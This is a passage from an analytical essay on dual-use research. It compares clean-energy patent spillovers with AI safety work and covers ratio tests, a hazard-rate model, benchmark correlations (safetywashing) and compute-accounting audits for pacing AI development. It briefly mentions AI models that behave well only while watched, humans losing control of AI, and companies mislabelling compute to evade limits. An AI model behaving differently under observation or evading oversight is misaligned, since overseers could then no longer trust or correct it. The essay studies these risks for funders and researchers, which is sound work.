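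Each sector's equation contains only its own scientists and its own past quality, so clean and dirty research never help each other. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this in a footnote, saying that improvements in fossil fuel technology should not directly improve renewable energy. The footnote also gives a general version, where a function of both sectors' past qualities replaces A_j(t − 1). Their main results still hold in this version if clean technology, once far enough ahead, can keep growing without further help from dirty knowledge. These spillovers are delayed, since clean scientists learn from dirty machines that already exist, whereas in the two-equation model a single year's spending yields both outputs.

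Jee and Srivastav (2024), in *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies*, studied how much clean technology draws on knowledge from dirty technology, using about 6 million patents that the United States granted between 1976 and 2020. They found that 7.5% of clean patents cite a dirty patent directly, another 65% connect to one through a chain of citations, and 27% have no connection. A citation doesn't prove that anyone learned from the cited patent, and a long chain of citations is even weaker evidence.

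Individual technologies also differ widely from the average. Geothermal energy relies on drilling and surveying methods that oil companies use, and the builders of the first offshore wind turbines followed templates from offshore oil, but solar panels have almost no direct links to dirty technology. In the two equations, b varies widely between lines of research, so a funder who used a single value for a whole field could be badly wrong about any particular project.

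Jee and Srivastav left out 31,053 patents that counted as both clean and dirty, about one for every eight clean patents. These patents are the energy sector's version of dual-output research. Jee and Srivastav excluded them because they wanted to study a radical switch to clean technology, and most of the excluded patents were for reducing pollution from carbon-intensive industry.

Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, builds the spillovers into the model from the start. In a version with one clean and one dirty technology, dirty technology stays dominant unless policy gives the economy a large push whenever

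Φ < η × (1 − α) × (σ − 1)

Here Φ is the total strength of the spillovers between the two technologies. On the right-hand side, σ measures how easily buyers substitute one technology for the other, η measures how much research output grows with the number of scientists, and 1 − α is the weight in production of the components that research improves. Together, these terms give the advantage that a leading technology gets from its larger market. Spillovers counteract this advantage because research on the lagging technology can build on advances in the leading one.

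When Φ is larger than the right-hand side, modest policies can change the direction of research, but their long-run effect is proportional to 1 / (Φ − η(1 − α)(σ − 1)). If the right-hand side is 0.5, raising Φ from 0.6 to 1 cuts that effect to a fifth. Stronger spillovers therefore make the change faster but smaller. Raising b and c in the two-equation model similarly narrows the range of reachable ratios from both ends, although that model has no mechanism for a laggard to catch up.

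Donald uses patent citations to estimate the spillovers and finds them strong enough to prevent dirty technology from locking in, in American transport and in electricity. A carbon price of $51 a tonne with a 30% subsidy for clean research would eventually raise the quality of clean technology relative to dirty by 92% in transport and 98% in electricity. Half of that change would take 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity.

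Spillovers also lower the best subsidy for clean research. Donald expresses subsidies as a percentage of the gap between private and social returns common to all innovation. Without spillovers, the best subsidy for clean transport starts at about 350% of that gap. With spillovers and a carbon price that covers the damage from pollution, it averages 38% over the first century, because some dirty research later contributes to clean research. Without a carbon price, the economy has to shut down dirty research to decarbonise, and clean research loses the spillovers from it, much as safety research loses out when a tax on capability also falls on safety.

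### Grey patents

Some car research produces both outputs in a single invention. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted car patents into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Within the dirty group they identified "grey" patents, for inventions that make combustion engines use less fuel. One of their examples covers a method for controlling fuel injection so that the engine wastes less fuel.

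A grey patent lowers the emissions of each car but also makes petrol cars cheaper to run, so people buy more of them. If the fuel used per kilometre falls by 10%, total emissions fall only if the distance people drive in such cars rises by less than about 11%. Carmakers can also use the improvement to make cars more powerful instead of saving fuel. Aghion and colleagues cite a finding that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80%.

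They then followed 3,412 patent holders from 1986 to 2005 to see what changed the mix. Where fuel prices were 10% higher, firms filed about 8% more clean patents and about 8% fewer purely dirty ones, and the effect on grey patents was too small to distinguish from zero. Higher public research subsidies were associated with more grey patents and had no clear effect on clean ones, probably because governments had directed most of the money at energy efficiency. The subsidies, which were meant to make transport cleaner, therefore seem mainly to have produced better combustion engines.

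The same data give some evidence on spillback. A firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents later filed about 1.4% more clean ones, while its stock of clean patents had no measurable effect on its dirty ones. This is encouraging because it resembles a positive b and a c near zero. When Aghion and colleagues separated grey patents from purely dirty ones, the increase in clean patents seemed to come from the grey ones, and firms with more grey patents later filed fewer purely dirty ones. Grey research may therefore be a step towards clean research as well as a way of prolonging the old engine, though splitting the categories made the estimates much less precise. Patent counts also don't measure the rebound in driving.

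### Where the comparison with energy fails

Most AI safety research resembles grey patents more than clean ones, because a method for making an AI system more honest becomes part of that system, whereas an electric car replaces a petrol car. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an economy with only one kind of machine, where research makes the machines either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies can still prevent disaster there, but they have to be permanent and they slow long-run growth, because cleaner machines never displace the existing technology. Anyone who hopes that a temporary push for AI safety would sustain itself, as in the better-known result about clean energy, has to explain what the safer technology would replace.

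The danger also arises earlier than it does with pollution. A design for a dirty engine causes pollution only when somebody builds the engine and burns fuel in it, and governments can measure and tax that fuel. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce current pollution and a research subsidy to redirect technology, and warn that relying on the tax alone would cost too much. A published method for engineering a virus is hazardous as soon as the wrong person reads it, and nobody can measure that hazard. In AI, a government can tax or limit computers and research spending, but safety researchers use those too, so either policy affects both rows of the model.

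Clean energy also has paying customers, whereas some protective research has none. Acemoglu and colleagues note that markets would direct no research towards pure public goods such as geoengineering. Companies will pay for safety methods that make an AI product more useful, but these methods are also likely to have the most spillback. A funder who leaves the choice of safety research to the market should therefore expect a higher c than the field could otherwise achieve. Funders can probably do the most good by supporting research that no company has a reason to fund.

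## Deciding whether a research line lowers risk on balance

Companies want some safety research for their products, so a funder needs a way to decide when such research is worth its spillback. Dual use is a matter of degree, so classifying a project as either safety or capability doesn't settle this. Critics of training on human feedback can accept that it made models safer. They object that the gain was too small to justify the acceleration in capabilities, and that it was mostly the kind of safety that sells products, which may do little to control a far more capable system.

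### The ratio test

AI safety researchers often use a ratio test, under which a project helps if it yields more safety per unit of capability than research as a whole does. The test assumes that a dangerous AI system becomes possible once the world's accumulated capability reaches some unknown threshold, and that the system is safe only if safety knowledge has reached its own unknown threshold by then.

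Suppose the system arrives at 1,000 units of capability, and research as a whole yields 1 unit of safety for every 10 of capability. The world then reaches the threshold with 100 units of safety. A project that yields 3 units of safety and 10 of capability leaves 990 units of capability for everyone else to produce, along with 99 units of safety, so the total rises to 102. If the project yields only half a unit of safety, the total falls to 99.5. In general,

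change in safety knowledge at the threshold = x − R × y

where x is the project's safety output, y is its capability output, and R is the safety that research as a whole yields per unit of capability. The change is positive when x/y is greater than R.

This test is easy to pass, since R covers all research that advances AI, including work on faster chips. A supporter of the test roughly guessed that capability research has a hundredfold lead over safety research. Even if the lead is only tenfold, a project that yields nine units of capability for each unit of safety passes. The same supporter had never seen a safety proposal that would yield more than ten units of capability for each unit of safety. Because nearly every safety project passes, the test is little help in choosing between them.

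Ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capability doesn't fix this. A project with 1 unit of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio, but a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability adds far more safety by the threshold (9.9 units if R is 0.1). Christiano has suggested scoring projects by their safety progress minus their acceleration, with an exchange rate between the two. The formula above does this, with R as the exchange rate.

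R should also describe the research that the project displaces. This is the last research before the threshold, and its ratio may differ from today's. A team that expects to have better projects later has to include them in what might be displaced. If this year's result has a ratio only slightly better than the world's and next year's would have a much better one, publishing this year's result could bring the threshold so close that next year's comes too late.

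The ratio test works only if contributions add up and are interchangeable. Ten small results about detecting deception must be able to replace one large result about controlling a deceptive system, and a unit of safety must be worth the same whatever other researchers have found. These assumptions could be roughly true if the field faces many separate obstacles and solving one does little for the others, but they would be false if all other results were useless without a single missing idea.

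The test also doesn't count extra time as a benefit in itself. In the example, a world that reaches 1,000 units of capability in 40 years has the same 100 units of safety as one that gets there in 10. Someone who expects research at the current ratio to end in disaster might still want the extra 30 years, in case something unexpected improves the odds.

### A version with a hazard rate

Giving time a value requires a model with dates in it. The derivation below is new here, but it starts from a hazard formula that Gan uses. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Cumulative hazard H is

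H = ∫ (h/u + k) × e^(−S) dF, from F = 0 to F = 1

Here h is the state hazard per month at a given level of capability and u is the pace, in capability gained per month, so h/u is the state hazard of passing through that level. The step hazard per unit of capability is k. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. S grows by σ each month, so its value at a given level is σ times the date that level is reached. As before, the chance of survival is e^(−H).

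Now suppose a project adds a small amount a to safety knowledge from the start and speeds up the pace at every level by a small fraction v. This has three effects on H:

- The extra knowledge lowers every hazard by the fraction a.
- Each level arrives earlier by the fraction v of its date, so safety researchers have had less time to prepare. This raises H by the fraction v × σ × t, where t is the average arrival date, weighted by how much hazard occurs at each level.
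- People spend less time at each level, which lowers H by the fraction v × θ, where θ is the share of the hazard that is state risk.

Adding these up gives

proportional change in H ≈ −a + v × (σt − θ)

so the project lowers risk if

a > v × (σt − θ)

The term in brackets converts a speed-up into an equivalent increase in hazard. For example, take σ = 0.086, which Gan fitted to one group's risk judgements, with t = 10 months and θ = 0.5. The term is then 0.36, so a 1% speed-up adds 0.36% to the hazard. A project with a = 0.5% and v = 0.5% passes, because it removes 0.5% of the hazard and adds 0.18%. A project with a = 0.1% and the same v fails, because it removes less than it adds.

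At this σ, the passing project adds as much knowledge as about 1.8 days of ordinary safety research, while its speed-up brings the average hazard forward by about 1.5 days. The failing project causes the same speed-up but adds about a third of a day's worth of knowledge. It also reduces state risk somewhat, but not enough to make up the difference.

The 10 months is a round number for illustration, and the answer is sensitive to it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario where the passage from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. Under Gan's formulas, the hazard-weighted average date is about 15.6 months, which more than doubles the risk added by a speed-up. The table compares this scenario with two cases where a speed-up lowers risk.

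| Case | Effect of a 1% speed-up on hazard | Project with a = 0.5%, v = 0.5% | Project with a = 0.1%, v = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.086, t = 10, θ = 0.5 | +0.36% | −0.32% | +0.08% |
| Gan's timing: t = 15.6 | +0.84% | −0.08% | +0.32% |
| Mostly state risk: t = 10, θ = 0.9 | −0.04% | −0.52% | −0.12% |
| Slower safety progress: t = 10, σ = 0.03 | −0.20% | −0.60% | −0.20% |

In the last two rows, even a project with no safety output would lower the hazard. The formula also assumes that the project speeds up everything, including the growth of the laboratory's computing. If the project makes capability research more productive but computing grows on its old schedule, later levels don't arrive as much sooner. With Gan's timing, a 1% gain in research productivity then raises the hazard by about 0.7%. In calculations that keep computing on its old schedule, Gan finds that faster capability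 research raises the hazard unless safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as the baseline assumes.

The timing of the speed-up also matters. Gan calculates the effect of a month's pause at different points in the 18 months, assuming that safety research continues at its usual rate and development then resumes along the same path. A pause at the start would reduce the cumulative hazard of 1.386 by 0.117. From month 15.9, a pause would increase the hazard, because the existing system is by then so dangerous and little of the danger is still to come. By the same reasoning, a project that shortened only the final two months would lower the hazard even if it contributed nothing to safety research. Few funders could target those months so precisely, and the result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when F reaches 1.

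### When faster progress lowers risk

Acceleration may be beneficial whether or not Gan's numbers are right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a general case for this in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Many earlier models assume that a world without technological progress would be perfectly safe. If some existing technology is risky, standing still is dangerous too, and progress can lower the risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for more safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

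The December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper starts from state risk, which falls when people spend less time at each level of technology. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. In their simulation, a ten-year leap forward from today raises the chance of long-run survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

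Step risk weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it. Faster growth leaves a fixed step risk unchanged, but it adds risk if trying several new technologies at once is more dangerous than trying them in turn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but say that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk, in a passage from the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). 2PM, a business newsletter, takes this to mean that slowing technological progress usually makes disaster more likely, and that cautious people should direct progress rather than slow it.

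That conclusion is too strong for a funder to apply to a single research line. The result is about speeding up all technology together, whereas dual-output research may advance capability without advancing most protective work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves, in which the hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by 1/(1 + t)². The second factor represents policies and tools that improve with time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

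The disagreement is therefore largely about σ. If σ is zero, safety improves only as technology does, and the condition becomes a > −vθ. Every acceleration then lowers the hazard or leaves it unchanged. If σ is large, safety improves month by month, and acceleration leaves fewer months for that improvement. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) mentions that it takes time to write economic policies and legal rules and to develop technical protections such as vaccines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers can use each generation of systems for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it.

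*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that automating AI research will speed up both safety and capability work, but that safety may gain less because it is harder to measure. To include this in the formula, suppose a 1% speed-up in capability research comes with a g% speed-up in safety research. The bracketed term then becomes (1 − g)σt − θ. With t = 10, acceleration stops being harmful once g reaches 0.42. With Gan's timing, g has to reach 0.63. Safety research therefore doesn't have to speed up as much as capability research for faster progress to be harmless, but nobody has measured g.

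In their argument from wealth, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments balance consumption against safety sensibly, or eventually will, and they say that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) names lack of coordination as one such obstacle. AI laboratories racing each other may not spend more on safety as they get richer, so a funder shouldn't count on that extra spending when judging a project that mainly helps them race.

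### What would have happened anyway

All of these calculations need a value for v, which has to be the project's counterfactual effect. Christiano has estimated the total effect for the field. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillback, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasons that even 10% more researchers working directly on capability would add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing. Safety researchers should add even less. He calls this a rough argument that people should check against the facts of each case.

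If he is right, safety research as a whole passes the test easily. With Gan's timing, a 1% speed-up raises the hazard by 0.84%, an amount safety researchers would remove in about three days at the assumed σ. A tenth of the field should remove more than that in 18 months.

Critics reply that an average misses the rare insight that changes the field. They argue that people who worry about advanced AI spend more time than most imagining it, and that some of them look for designs more interesting than a larger version of the current one. They cite human feedback as one idea that spread and interpretability as a likely source of others. Christiano answers that the field has consistently overrated clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. He thinks safety-minded people sped up AI mostly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. They knew this would advance capabilities, so he doesn't consider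 it a by-product of safety research. The small gain from the H3 architecture fits his account so far.

A funder can allow for rare insights without settling the argument. A project with a 1 in 200 chance of speeding up progress by 20% has an expected v of 0.1%, even though its most likely effect is zero. It needs an a of at least 0.04% in the first case in the table, or 0.08% with Gan's timing. Most samples of a few dozen past projects would contain no such insight, so averaging over them would tend to miss this effect.

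People also defend spillback on the grounds that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery, but this isn't a reason to fund a project. It is often true of mainstream work, where a rival may be only months behind, but the same rival would usually have produced the safety benefit too. If a project brings a method forward by one month, both a and v shrink to a month's worth, so the project matters less but passes or fails as before.

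The exception is a project whose two outputs are not equally redundant. Suppose a method has a = 0.5% and v = 2%. In the first case in the table, the harm from the speed-up is 0.72%, which exceeds a, so the project fails. If companies would soon have found three quarters of the speed-up for commercial reasons, but nobody else would have worked on the safety use, v falls to 0.5% and the project passes. The reverse can happen when a theorist works on an unusual idea that nobody else is pursuing, because any capability that comes out of it is fully attributable to the theorist.

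### Research that takes a long sequence of steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI, rejects the claim that a project is good on balance whenever it advances alignment more than capability. He thinks most such projects do more harm than good, because alignment research is not all interchangeable and some of it cannot go faster with more people.

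His example assumes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, all at the same time if there are enough people. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 person-years but brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, so the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even though the project's ratio of safety to capability looks excellent.

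Soares expects finding the right concepts to be the slow part. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, finds a better approach. Three rounds of that would be hard to fit into five years, however many people joined the field. By contrast, thousands of people can observe how current models behave at the same time. Soares therefore looks more favourably on theoretical work that might also advance capability, provided the researchers don't publish anything likely to bring advanced AI much closer.

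Critics of the argument note that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the hardest kind of human work to do in parallel, while engineering goes much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. A defender replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to solve it, and that large teams become useful only once somebody does. The weight the argument deserves depends on whether alignment still needs new concepts. A funder who thinks refining current training methods will be enough can mostly disregard the argument.

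The size of the loss in Soares's example also depends on the dates he chose. Suppose instead that the longest sequence of steps could take anything from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. If AI is 26 years away, researchers have a 40% chance of finishing in time. Losing two years reduces that chance to 35%, while losing a week reduces it by about 0.05 percentage points. Five points is still a lot to lose for work that a larger team could have done later, but a project that brings AI forward by a few days could easily do more good than harm.

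Capability research, too, may involve slow steps that must be done in order. If so, spillback that only helps with work that can be done in parallel hardly changes when advanced AI arrives, and the most harmful spillback is a result that lets capability researchers skip a step they would otherwise have had to wait for.

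## Measuring the safety and capability outputs of a research line

The ratio test and the hazard condition both need a number for what a project adds to safety and another for what it adds to capability. Researchers have tried to get these numbers by testing the models the research produces and by measuring its inputs, mostly computing power.

Model testing is used alongside a standard for what safety research should be. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability. Under this standard, researchers should minimize a safety project's capability externality, which is the general capability it produces as a by-product. The standard is much stricter than the ratio test, which nearly every safety project passes.

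Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an AI system meets an unfamiliar situation or behaves unusually, so that an operator or an automatic fail-safe can step in. A plot can show how well image classifiers detect anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If more accurate classifiers also detect anomalies better, the points form a rising line, and a project can move up the line just by making a classifier more accurate. To meet the standard, a project has to raise a classifier's anomaly detection above the line without greatly increasing its accuracy.

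### The benchmark method

The same idea works for language models, with a score for general ability in place of ImageNet accuracy:

1. Give many existing models the same ability tests and combine the results into one capability score per model.
2. Give those models a safety test.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the slope β, which is how many points the safety score rises for each point of capability.
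4. Train one model with the new technique and an otherwise identical one without it. Call the difference in their safety scores ΔS and the difference in their capability scores ΔG.
5. Subtract the safety gain that the extra ability predicts:

safety gain beyond ability = ΔS − β × ΔG

Suppose β is 4. A technique that raises safety by 10 points and capability by 0.5 has a remainder of 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. If the technique instead raised capability by 2.5, the remainder would be zero, meaning that any other way of raising capability by that much would probably have improved safety equally. The remainder approximates the technique's safety output, and ΔG measures the part of its capability output that appears in the model itself.

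The measured safety output of a research line depends on the units of the safety score. Percentage points make late progress on safety look trivial. A filter that goes from blocking 99% of dangerous requests to 99.9% gains only 0.9 percentage points, but it lets through a tenth as many. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines", using k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. On that scale, going from 90% to 99% is a gain of one, and so is going from 99% to 99.9%.

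### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the first three steps to 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. It used twelve ability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the results on a common scale. The capability score was the weighted sum of these results that varied most across the models. It captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

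Ren and colleagues correlated models' scores on each safety test with their capability scores and with the amount of computing used to train them, where that amount was known or could be estimated. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100% if ranking the models by safety and by capability gives the same order, and negative if models tend to get less safe as they get more able. The researchers treat anything under 40% as low.

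Two of the safety tests measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, which developers often present as alignment. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from two anonymous models. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that another language model grades.

| Comparison | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chat models | 78.7% | 79.8% |
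| Chatbot Arena, chat models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| MT-Bench, base models | 64.2% | not given |
| For scale: two ability tests, on average | 67.5% | not applicable |
| For scale: mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams | 81.5% | not applicable |

MT-Bench scores correlate with general ability more closely than typical ability tests correlate with each other. Some of the best base models outscore many chat models on it, despite lacking the training meant to align chat models. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher alignment score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found the same pattern in many safety tests but not all, and it was hard to predict from argument alone which tests would be exceptions. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with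 ability.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 26 models. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 30% to 80% for Chatbot Arena, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low, and roughly 55% to 90% for MT-Bench. The true ranges are probably wider because several models come from the same family.

These results also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so a funder judging a project now should recompute them with current models. Some of the capability tests need replacing too. Leading models answer nearly every question correctly on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so it is no longer useful for ranking them.

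Even with newer tests, capability has no natural unit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a trait extracted from test scores gives a distorted picture of capability, partly because the tests themselves depend on the models. One of its examples is the time horizon measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

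This objection does not apply to Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models. It mostly does not apply to the subtraction in step 5 either, provided that β comes from models of about the same ability as the one under test. But a statement that a project raised capability by 0.5 means little until someone converts it into something like months of ordinary progress.

### What correlation across models can't show

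A funder wants to know about a project, but a correlation only describes a test. The interpretability research that helped the designers of H3 did not improve any model's score by itself, so the benchmark method would have given it a capability output of zero. Human feedback is a more worrying case because it may have drawn a great deal of investment into the field, yet a capability score built from the tests on which InstructGPT at first did worse could have recorded a loss. Tests on models measure only the direct route to hazardous capability. They miss the indirect routes through revenue, reused ideas and people who change jobs.

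Safety scores miss some safety outputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that it is simplistic to demand that all research reduce risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes. A project that halves the cost of a safeguard might persuade developers to use it without changing any safety score.

The slope β can also mislead. The companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe. Safety and capability would then rise together across models even if capability contributed nothing to safety, and subtracting β × ΔG would penalise a project for an effect that doesn't exist. Comparing with training compute doesn't solve this, because the same companies have the most compute. Estimating β from several sizes of one model, all trained in the same way by one developer, gives a better slope.

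A safety test may also not measure anything related to catastrophe. Users of Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they like, so a model that would help somebody build a biological weapon could do very well there, as could one that behaves well only while people are watching. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a test good. A test that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero and would easily pass that check, so a funder should also check that the test ranks models the same way when repeated.

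Defenders of alignment research distinguish what a system can do from what it is trying to do, and worry that in a new situation a system might keep its abilities but not its intended goals. Ren and colleagues reply that many such distinctions made no difference in the data. That is a good argument against using preference scores as evidence of alignment, but a weaker one against the distinction itself, because 80 conversations with a grader would not reveal a capable system with the wrong goals. Ren and colleagues partly concede this, saying that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment tests fail to capture them.

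A safety gain that comes with capability is still a gain. If a more capable model gives a nurse fewer wrong doses, patients are safer, whatever the correlation. The reason to subtract the part of the gain that capability predicts is that companies will make their models more capable anyway, so a philanthropist need not pay for it. Greater capability also has effects that the safety test may not cover. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable system is less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. A research line with a remainder of zero after the subtraction could therefore lower the risk of accidents and raise the risk of misuse, and its overall effect would depend on which change is larger.

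### Counting compute instead

Inputs are easier to count than effects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company divides its compute. The company reports this because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (also reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). One week is a short sample, and a single large training run could lower the share. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

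Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% in Gan's reference case, which is a share of a laboratory's total compute. Capability research gets 50% of total compute in that case, so safety has about 9% of research compute. Anthropic's share is therefore about a third lower than Gan's assumption.

Measures of safety research depend heavily on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify it and publish the totals. In their example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research, and another 4% to classifiers that detect misuse by customers. If the other research counts as safety, including the classifiers doubles the safety share from 4% to 8%.

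The hardest jobs to label are those that improve both safety and capability. Suppose a laboratory spends 4% of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 10% on training that makes a model both more honest and more useful, and 86% on everything else. Its safety share is 4% if mixed work counts as capability and 14% if it counts as safety. Splitting the mixed work in half gives 9%, but nothing about the training justifies that split or any other. The laboratory could report the mixed work separately, so that readers know the safety share lies between 4% and 14%.

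Dean and Larsen count compute as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. Under that rule, all training on human feedback is capability research, and its safety output isn't counted. The rule makes sense for their purpose, which is to limit how fast AI advances. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a detailed definition for the same purpose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They explain that wrongly exempting capability work undermines a limit more than wrongly including harmless work. Calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would be simple and hard to cheat, they note, but would leave no exempt compute for improving safety. They also say their definition doesn't measure whether an activity really improves capability, because the boundary is too fuzzy.

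A funder choosing between safety projects has a different problem, because a useful project wrongly labelled as capability research goes unfunded. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit compute. But a theorist's idea that lets capability researchers skip a slow step may need almost no computing and could have more spillback than a thousand hours on a large cluster.

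People also have a reason to game labels once money or permission depends on them. Dean and Larsen expect companies to face pressure to misclassify capability work, perhaps without anyone intending to deceive. They suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects labelled as non-capability, chosen at random with probability proportional to compute. If 10% of that compute is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45%. Reviewers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

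Dean and Larsen think further auditing could keep a company's error at about 6% even if the company tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. An audit of that quality could verify a large cut in capability research but not a doubling of safety research.

### A measurement plan for one project

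Suppose a team seeks funding to train language models to reply "I don't know" instead of giving a made-up answer. The funder provisionally classifies the project as mainly safety research. Companies would also want such a method, so the funder needs to check that classification.

Before any training starts, the team and the funder write down which tests they will use and which results would change the classification. The team then does the following:

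1. It estimates β from several sizes of one model family, and checks that the safety test gives stable results when repeated.
2. It trains five pairs of models. The two models in a pair are identical except that one learns with the new method, and both use the same amount of compute.
3. It measures honesty and general ability in every model, and asks paid raters which model of each pair they would rather use. Ability tests alone can miss what makes a model sell.
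4. It repeats the honesty test on unfamiliar subjects, under pressure from a user who insists on an answer, and on a larger model if it can get access to one.
5. It logs its compute and working time as safety, capability or both.
6. After six months and again after two years, somebody outside the team asks who has used the method and what they would have done without it.

Suppose the honesty score rises by 10 points with a standard error of 2, and the capability score by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. With β at 4, the remainder is 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, so the honesty gain is very unlikely to come from extra capability or chance. The estimate of β hardly matters here because the method changed capability so little. The remainder would be 8.5 points with β at 3 and 7.5 with β at 5.

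| Result | Classification |
|---|---|
| Honesty +10, ability +0.5, raters indifferent, no commercial use | Mainly protective, as first thought |
| Honesty +10, ability +2.5 | Capability research, with a safety benefit that other improvements would also have brought |
| Honesty +10 on the original test, no gain on unfamiliar subjects | Little safety output, so even slight spillback counts against it |
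| Honesty +10, ability unchanged, raters strongly prefer the new model | Dual-output research, with revenue as the likely route |
| Any of these, and a capability team later adopts the method | Dual-output research, if that team says it had no good alternative |

Five pairs of small models cost little compared with a frontier training run, and a funder about to commit several years of support may find it worth the expense to learn whether spillback exists. The follow-up interviews cost even less, but they need their own budget line because the grant will probably have ended before the second round.

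## Testing whether a research line can be purely protective

Model tests and follow-up interviews cost money, and a funder could skip them for any research line that was certain to have no capability output. Telescope surveys for asteroids and methods for checking that a country is keeping an AI agreement look like candidates.

### A strict claim and a testable one

In the strict sense, a research line is purely protective only if it has no open route of spillback for any user, including hostile and careless ones, for as long as anybody knows the result. Nobody could reuse its ideas for something dangerous, sell its results to fund such work, or take its skills to a weapons programme. Since nobody can withdraw a published result, the claim has to hold even for technologies that don't exist yet.

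Even encryption that withstands quantum computers is not purely protective in the strict sense, because it can hide the messages of people building a weapon. One counterexample refutes the claim that a research line is purely protective in this sense, but no amount of evidence can prove the claim, because nobody can observe every future user.

A weaker claim is that a research line's capability output is negligible. Someone who makes it has to specify the period, the users and the amount that counts as negligible. For example, a virologist might claim that a project will not bring any bioweapons programme forward by more than a week in the next five years. After five years, a reviewer could look for evidence that the claim was false.

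### Finding asteroids and deflecting them

Defence against asteroids involves finding them, working out their orbits, and deflecting any that are heading for Earth. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, supported a survey but opposed developing the means of deflection in advance.

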